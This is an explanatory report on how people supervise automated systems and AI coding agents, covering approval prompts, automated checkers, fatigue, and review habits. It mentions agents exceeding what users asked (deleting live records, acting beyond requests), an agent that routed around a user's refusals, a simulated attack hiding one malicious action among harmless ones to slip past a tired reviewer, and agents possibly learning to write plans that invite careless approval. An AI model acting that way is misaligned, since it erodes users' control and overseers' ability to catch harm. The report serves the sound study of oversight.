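Mackworth's subjects only had to watch, but real supervisors usually have other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found that this greatly affects how well people monitor. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simple computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

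For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied.

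These people could monitor the automation well for at least half an hour, but they stopped when they had other tasks and the automation's performance never changed. Parasuraman and colleagues call this "complacency" (their quotation marks), which is a little unfair. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is reasonable to neglect the one that a machine is already doing. Making the automation fail more often on purpose might keep people alert, but Bainbridge warns that operators would then stop trusting it.

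People can also overlook an error while looking straight at the machine's advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis, which participants could check against the system's readings before acting. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of them had not made all the necessary checks. People who had seen the aid fail during training were more careful.

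Manzey and colleagues then ran the simulation with 56 engineering students and three versions of the aid. One gave only a diagnosis, the next also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the whole response once the participant confirmed its diagnosis and plan. To check most faults, participants had to open two to four readings, with one mouse click each. All three aids improved performance on the main task, but they also led to over-reliance to about the same extent, even when the aid gave only a diagnosis.

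A second experiment suggested that participants went wrong in three ways. Some didn't check every relevant reading, and others saw that the readings contradicted the aid but trusted it anyway. A third group apparently looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. The third error is the most troubling for anyone who approves an agent's commands, because the approval history would look the same as a careful reviewer's.

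Not all the evidence links more automation to less checking. In a 2002 experiment on a similar simulation, people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than one that only made recommendations, and they coped better when the more automated aid broke down. But Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups were under different time pressure, and that practice also had strong effects.

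### More automation, better days and worse failures

Single experiments had pointed in different directions, so two of these researchers helped carry out a meta-analysis, published in 2014, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it went further along the sequence from gathering information to carrying out actions. The analysis ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and tested whether scores rose or fell with it. A correlation of +1 means that scores rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that they fell with every step, and 0 means that there was no overall trend.

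| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results when the machine failed. In the meta-analysis, this is called the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further.

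The first result is the best supported. The workload figure narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. More automation went with less workload in six experiments and more workload in two, and four showed no connection. Situation awareness got worse with more automation in five experiments, showed no effect in four and improved in two. Most participants were students, and the method recorded whether a difference was significant but not how large it was.

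The sharpest pattern appeared in six experiments comparing machines that only gathered and analysed information with machines that also recommended or chose an action. Adding recommendations or choices had a correlation of +0.68 with ordinary performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, though the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. The suggested explanation is that people keep track of the situation when they choose actions themselves.

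The meta-analysis therefore advises designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if a breakdown would be serious. This is different from having them approve actions the machine has already chosen. A developer who discusses two possible fixes with an agent and picks one would probably be better placed to notice an odd command later than one who has only been clicking "yes".

### How many machines can one person supervise?

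Someone who no longer approves each action can supervise several machines at once. Robotics researchers call the number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from how long a robot can do without attention and how much attention it then needs:

Machines per supervisor = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Suppose an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's time. The formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents, where the added 1 is the agent the person is attending to. Each agent needs the person for 4 minutes out of every 24, so six agents take up all of the person's time.

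The problem with this answer is that it leaves the supervisor of six agents no spare time and requires the agents to need help in perfect rotation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In a 24-minute cycle, 70% is just under 17 minutes, which is enough for four agents.

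Cummings and Mitchell studied people in charge of several drones and added the time that a drone spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Both kinds of waiting go into the formula next to attention time:

Machines per supervisor = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 4 minutes on average, the result drops from 6 to 3.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, waiting cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the largest part of that waiting came from operators not noticing a problem. Under management by exception, which removes most of the queue of requests, the predicted number still fell by 36% because the operator had to notice when something went wrong.

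An AI agent that waits for approval only loses time, whereas under background monitoring the waiting time is when harm builds up.

The unattended time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Goodrich measure it up to the point where the robot's performance falls below an acceptable level, whether or not the robot stops. A robot can seem to be making good progress towards its target while heading into a dead end. So the time a coding agent runs before asking a question, which Anthropic measured, is not the unattended time in the formula. If the password agent went wrong after four minutes and needed four minutes of attention to correct, one person could have supervised only two such agents, even if each would have worked for an hour without asking a question.

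Greater autonomy doesn't necessarily raise the number of agents one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic, which takes so long to write that the user gains nothing. Reviewing an agent's work could have the same effect. If a better agent can work for 40 minutes instead of 20, but leaves changes that take 10 minutes to understand, one person can supervise five agents instead of six. The person may still get more done, because each agent does more between reviews.

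Researchers have since moved away from the original formula. According to *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), the older models are too optimistic because unattended time reflects both what the robot can do and how the person behaves. A nervous supervisor who checks a robot every two minutes makes it look less capable than it is. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues report that their new model is more accurate than the common ones based on unattended time. The old formula is better used to set an upper limit than to plan staffing.

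### What carries over to AI agents

The limits on attention are human, so there is little reason to expect them to disappear when the machine is a language model. The essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to office work where a person monitors AI agents doing the job. The 1993 flight simulation may match the use of AI agents even more closely, because a developer with an agent running in another window is normally busy with something else.

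Agents are harder to supervise than aircraft in one respect. A pilot knows the altitude that the autopilot should hold, and a plant operator can see the target value next to the actual one. The undersea arm did only what its operator had programmed it to do. A coding agent chooses its own method, so there is often no expected sequence of actions to compare with the real one. Pilots did worst when the automation did more than they expected, and an agent's user may have no definite expectation at all.

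Most coding agents can stop when something goes wrong, and if their work is in version control, someone can undo it and take an hour to understand the problem. An aircraft can't pause in mid-air while the crew works out what is wrong, which is why so much of this research concerns people who have to take over a failing system by hand. The findings on breakdowns are therefore less worrying for an agent in a sandbox than for a pilot. They apply more strongly to an agent that runs a live service, where stopping may cause an outage and someone has to keep the service going without the agent. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap.

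Agents are also better at communicating than the automation in these experiments. Olson complains that cockpit systems can't infer the pilot's intent, don't explain their actions, can't ask about an ambiguous instruction, and don't warn that they are near their limits. The flight computer on the plane to Cali could not ask whether "R" meant a beacon in the opposite direction. A language model could ask such a question, and it could also explain its reasons before deleting a table, although the explanation may be wrong and adds to what the user has to read.

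The largest difference is who can do the monitoring. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms because people can't keep looking for rare faults, but an alarm in a chemical plant needed a known limit for each reading, such as a maximum temperature. An automated checker needs no such limit, because it can judge a command that nobody anticipated. It doesn't get bored after half an hour, and it can examine thousands of actions while the user does something else. The user then has to catch whatever it misses, much like the people in the flight simulation, who had plenty of other work to do while an automated routine found most of the malfunctions.

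## Does approving each action catch dangerous ones?

Requiring approval for each action lets a person stop a dangerous one if they notice the danger and care enough to refuse. In an experiment with 1,053 people, about six in seven approved a plainly dangerous command.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an automated checker would replace approval as the default in Claude Code. The company had hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

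The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people refused 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
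| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One might hope that a person and a checker would cover each other's mistakes. Here, requiring both to agree would have stopped 943 commands instead of the checker's 937. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed, so a command that got past the software was, if anything, more likely to get past the person too. (Six refusals are too few to be sure of this.)

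The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to change the default and wanted users to accept the change. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, found it easy to believe that people can't safely approve actions all day, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got past the checker.

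The testers weren't working on their own code either and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose company's data is at stake. Some may have seen the danger and reasonably not cared. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

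On the other hand, the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous. The command that deleted the session table in the password story would have looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know which database it would reach. People presumably miss more commands of that kind, and so does the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the checker let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. A catch rate also means little without a false-block rate, since a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

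These problems make the exact figures unreliable, but the gap between the testers and the checker is large. If developers at work refused such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would refuse 41% of them, less than half the share the checker blocked.

### What a 97% approval rate can't tell you

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most requests are safe and ought to be approved, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users click without reading. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many do, and may be right.

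If 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9%. Two developers might each approve 97% and so refuse 300. One reads every request and refuses all ten dangerous ones, plus 290 others because the agent was going about the job clumsily. The other refuses 300 at random and, on average, stops 0.3 of the ten. Their approval rates are the same, so to tell them apart, someone has to show them a command that is known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did.

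Users' choice of settings is harder to explain away. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that switches off nearly all approval prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any Python or JavaScript program, which can delete files just as a shell command can.

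Some of these users were no doubt working in a sandbox where little could go wrong. Others weren't so lucky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative for a sensible decision. (Some cases had both problems.)

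A fair test therefore compares the checker with what users do when they control approval, including turning it off. Anthropic attempted a narrower comparison, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker.

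I would put less weight on this than on the experiment.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and users chose their own mode. If the software flags more harmless sessions in one mode than the other, the percentages will differ even if both modes are equally safe.

### Why plans get more attention than commands

The same users who refuse 3% of individual requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts. This is partly because sending a plan back is an ordinary step in writing it, so many of the rejections come from users who wanted a different approach and saw no danger.

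Plans are also easier to judge. A user gets one plan for a whole task but may get dozens of requests while the agent carries it out. The plan is in plain language and describes what the user wants done, which they know well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, whereas most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Approving a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` means approving everything in that file.

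Developers seem to watch for misunderstandings more than for danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the first two problems clearly, but it may not include a dangerous command, as the password story illustrates.

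### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues asked about both. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

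The 61% is less alarming than it sounds, because it would include a developer who approves every web search without close review but reads every deletion. For single types of action, the share of developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside services. Wu and colleagues also note that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

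Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. These developers were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. So the people who delegated the most tended to pay the least attention to the approval prompts that remained. Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The survey can't establish causation, but the difference remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents.

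Salerno and colleagues asked about this more directly. Of their respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Most (77%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which 86% approved something clearly dangerous. The two groups had different things at stake, but people also tend to overestimate how careful they are.

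### Fatigue is only part of the problem

The usual explanation for careless approval is approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve too many requests stop paying attention to them. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approval prompts defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time.

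Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out what follows if reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity, and then gets worse by two percentage points with each further request:

Chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed − capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, 50% of them after 50 requests, and 20%, the minimum, after 65. Turan applied this model to 125 coding actions, most of them risky or ambiguous. When the reviewer judged all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When software sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions and allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, including some that the software had allowed.

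An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software asked the reviewer about roughly 88% of routine actions, and never succeeded when it asked about roughly 26%.

Turan says these results follow from the assumption that people tire in this way, and no people took part. The model also starts with a generous estimate of how many dangerous actions people catch. Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, so they would have missed most of them even if they had never tired. Fatigue may also not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command's position in the session was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked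 through prompts quickly.

### Fewer and clearer questions

People do better in some conditions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved.

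The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the seven unrequested actions 60% of the time and allowed the actions that the task needed 94% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. Their answers depended on the action: 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

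60% is much better than 13.6%, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Yan's participants saw few prompts and could understand all of them. They also had more reason to be suspicious, because two in five actions went too far, whereas a developer may see one bad request in a thousand.

Yan's other two groups complicate the idea that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. In one, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left ten for the user to decide, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. Users still approved 46% of those seven, even though they made up most of the prompts. In the other group, people wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then saw only 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unrequested actions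 they were asked about.

That last figure is partly a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompt. But even counting the automatic blocks, this group's rate of stopping dangerous actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve each action by hand. Yan can't say why. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution, and people were less wary afterwards. This group felt no less in control than the others.

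Checking more carefully doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but not in the way that would have exposed the defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they found few defects as on those where they found many.

### Where approval is still worth the interruption

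In the announcement that made the checker the default, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its March article, it concedes that switching to the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

Careful approval takes time, so it suits a small number of requests. A developer who spends eight seconds on each of 200 requests takes about 27 minutes, and eight seconds is rarely enough to find out which database a command will reach. In roughly the same time, the developer could spend five minutes on each of five requests and would have a good chance of finding out.

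Those five should include the actions that nobody can undo, because a later review would come too late. Users also have an advantage over any checker, because they know what they agreed to. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it.

People need to know what they are approving. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that prompts should preview which files or resources an action will change. They have not tested whether such previews improve decisions, and list this as a hypothesis for future studies.

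In the password story, an approval prompt might have shown only a command to delete everything in a table called "sessions". A preview could have added that the table was in the live database, held 48,000 records and had no recent backup. Software would have to get those facts from the database itself, because the agent believed it was clearing out old test data and would probably have told the developer so in any preview it wrote.

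## How do people supervise agents once they stop approving each step?

Developers who stop approving each action usually still supervise the agent, but mostly before it starts and after it finishes. While it runs, they check on it occasionally or do something else. The largest study of the question supports a more optimistic view, that experienced users watch their agents more actively than beginners do.

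### What Anthropic's usage data shows

Anthropic published the study in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, including when users interrupted the agent. It also took a random sample of 998,481 actions from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic had no reliable way to group these actions into sessions, so it judged each one separately. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it, and the researchers checked Claude's answers against internal data where they could.

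Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

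In the API data, humans were less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. However, customers may also review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see, and the figures don't count that review.

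About 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 400-action session would include about three, although such actions are presumably common in some jobs and absent from others.

Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks that a system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few kinds of work scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests. So people may be giving agents the most freedom where little can go wrong, which would make light supervision more reasonable.

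### Do experienced users watch more closely?

In a heading about the same results, the news site The Decoder wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only four interruptions per 100 turns.

An interruption is also weak evidence that someone was watching. Only 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. For example, a developer who comes back from lunch and stops an agent that has been stuck for half an hour raises the interruption rate without having monitored the agent.

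Some of the rise in interruptions may be because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while those who have switched prompts off have to interrupt it. Users approved about 93% of prompts at around that time. If a manually approved turn had three prompts, roughly 20% of those turns would include a refusal. Beginners approved manually in 80% of sessions, so they would refuse something in about 16% of turns and interrupt in 5%, for a total of 21%. Experienced users approved manually in 60% of sessions, so they would refuse something in about 12% of turns and interrupt in 9%, also a total of 21%. Three prompts per turn is a guess, and the total would fall with experience if there were more and rise if there were fewer.

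Anthropic mentions that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. In its data, users interrupt more as tasks get more complex. New users also started with approval switched on by default and had to change a setting to avoid it, so part of the growth in auto-approval may reflect how long people took to change that setting.

The experienced users may also have differed from the beginners from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Most beginners will never use the tool that heavily. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on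 their hardest tasks doubled.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data on almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they objected after it had stopped, by correcting it, rejecting its output or reporting that something didn't work. Although these developers were early adopters, they interrupted about as often as the beginners in Anthropic's study, but the two studies may count turns differently.

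Baumann and colleagues also found that the share of sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user kept rose from less than 20% in February to over half in recent months. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The agent may have produced better code, or users may have checked it less. The code they kept introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote, so less checking is a plausible explanation, although the tasks may have differed.

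The rise in interruptions shows that many people who stop approving actions still monitor their agents, though it doesn't show that they watch more closely than before.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to get a missing password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

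These questions involve a person without requiring them to watch. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. Baumann and colleagues, whose data includes several other agents, report that agents rarely ask for clarification. Both can be true, because an agent can ask more often than users interrupt it and still ask in only a small share of turns.

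The larger problem is that an agent asks only when it is unsure. The agent in the password story mistook live customer records for old test data, so it had no reason to ask whether it could delete them.

### Seven stages of supervising an agent

Usage data can show that a user stopped an agent, but not what the user was doing beforehand. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers who thought aloud while working on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents. The researchers used these diagrams and their observations to expand Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control to seven.

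| Stage | What the developer does | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success | The plan is now also the agent's first instruction |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and edits as they appear | Little |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New stage |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Used to be part of monitoring |
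| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Now covers only corrections |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the work by hand | Used to be part of intervening |
| Update Assets | Writes lessons into files for later jobs | Used to be the supervisor's own learning |

What developers do while they wait for an agent differs most clearly from the older research, in which someone was supposed to be watching whenever the machine ran. One developer used the time to plan another job and start a second agent. Another did other work or watched YouTube. Some alternated between reading the agent's output and leaving it to run, and stopped it if something looked badly wrong when they returned.

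Review became a separate stage that developers did after the agent had finished, often in several passes. One developer first checked how many tests passed and then tried out the new feature by hand. Another explained that a plan can't contain everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses at the rest, and the developer sees those guesses only in review. If developers find a problem, they either tell the agent to fix it or fix it themselves, and then review the work again.

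People can choose to update assets, which are mostly instruction files and project notes that the agent reads at the start of later jobs. Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit threads, where one developer described keeping a file of every mistake the agent had made. Others turned repeated corrections into programs that run automatically, for example after every edit, because an agent can't skip them as it might overlook a written instruction. These updates reduce the supervision that later jobs need, but only for mistakes that somebody noticed.

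In an initial sample of 30 threads, the researchers collected 1,114 comments about supervision. Of these, 366 were about reviewing finished work and only 73 were about monitoring. People may write more about review because it's harder, so the counts don't measure how they spend their time. But developers described planning more so that they could monitor less. One advised writing down what "done" means before the agent starts, for example that one test passes and nothing outside a certain file changes. In the password story, that rule would have prohibited changes to the session table.

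The seven stages describe what developers do without showing that it works, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether better planning makes it safe to monitor less. They also showed participants Sheridan's model before asking for the diagrams, which may have influenced the result. And we can learn little from 40-minute tasks about how people supervise an agent that runs overnight.

### Good reasons and bad reasons to look away

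Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose several ways of overseeing an agent:

- 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped it when necessary
- 52.3% checked the result afterwards
- 50.5% set limits beforehand
- 40.2% let it run with little active monitoring
- 30.8% reviewed changes step by step
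- 26.2% watched which files it read

At least 10 of the 107 respondents must have chosen both interrupting the agent and letting it run with little monitoring, so the same person may do either, depending on the job. Most respondents (70.1%) said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% paid less after the agent had performed reliably several times. Both are sensible in principle. Time pressure is a worse reason to pay less attention, because a deadline doesn't make a mistake any less harmful. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing and releasing the agent's work without reading any of it.

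Even people who want to follow what an agent is doing can find it difficult. In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals.

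*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 and describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Live monitoring was rare, and most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect this was because participants gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check. If so, developers who now delegate much longer jobs can't rely on the same habit.

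Participants relied on four shortcuts to save time in review. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed the tests, and that a quick look would reveal any problem. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer read every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, found that it "looked legit", and released it.

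The first two of these shortcuts would have missed the deletion in the password story. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much for anyone to check in full. Even if they are necessary, a developer who relies on them often confirms only what the agent has already reported. The sample is also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large company as the researchers.

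### Does using agents make people worse at supervising them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people become worse supervisors the longer they use agents. Their skills fade because they do less of the work themselves, as with Bainbridge's plant operators. Beginners may never acquire those skills, and supervisors come to depend more on shortcuts.

Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that industrial controllers didn't have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If they treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work, an agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that make careless approval more likely. Mitchell and colleagues infer this possible effect from how training works and have not observed it.

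Most of their evidence comes from activities other than supervising agents. They cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and complaints that programmers posted online. The colonoscopy study makes it plausible that skills can fade, but none of this evidence shows that people who supervise agents for months get worse at catching agents' mistakes.

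An experiment on programmers comes closer. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their own code and extended it with only the chatbot's help.

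The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They were somewhat better at extending their code, but only because they started from a better version, and they did worse after the researchers adjusted for that. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less, though this may be because they were less interested.

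Students understood less of the code they didn't write, even when they could review every edit. The study didn't test whether they could catch an agent's mistakes, and a session of about an hour can't show that anyone lost a skill. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. But students who knew more about web programming beforehand understood their code better in both groups. If that knowledge fades after months of delegation, their reviews will presumably get worse too.

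Anthropic suggests that experienced users may have developed better instincts for when to step in, which seems to contradict Mitchell and colleagues. Both could be right, since a developer may get better at recognising when an agent is stuck but worse at judging whether its database code is safe. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months and test both abilities.

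Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user is supposed to authorise as it works. They partly accept that better tools would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and users rarely study them in detail.

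### Keeping supervisors in practice

The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall into six groups:

- **Deliberate friction:** the user writes down their own answer before seeing the agent's.
- **Fewer, larger decisions:** the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Checks on the reviewer:** the company plants known errors in the agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do with baggage screeners.
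- **Practice:** people regularly do the job without AI.
- **Workload:** they take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs in shifts.
- **Incentives:** the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work, and the company doesn't reward sheer output.

Planted errors would test reviewers much as the dangerous command tested the people in Anthropic's experiment. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that checks on reviewers are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Practice also has a drawback, since a developer who works without an agent one day in ten loses its help on that day.

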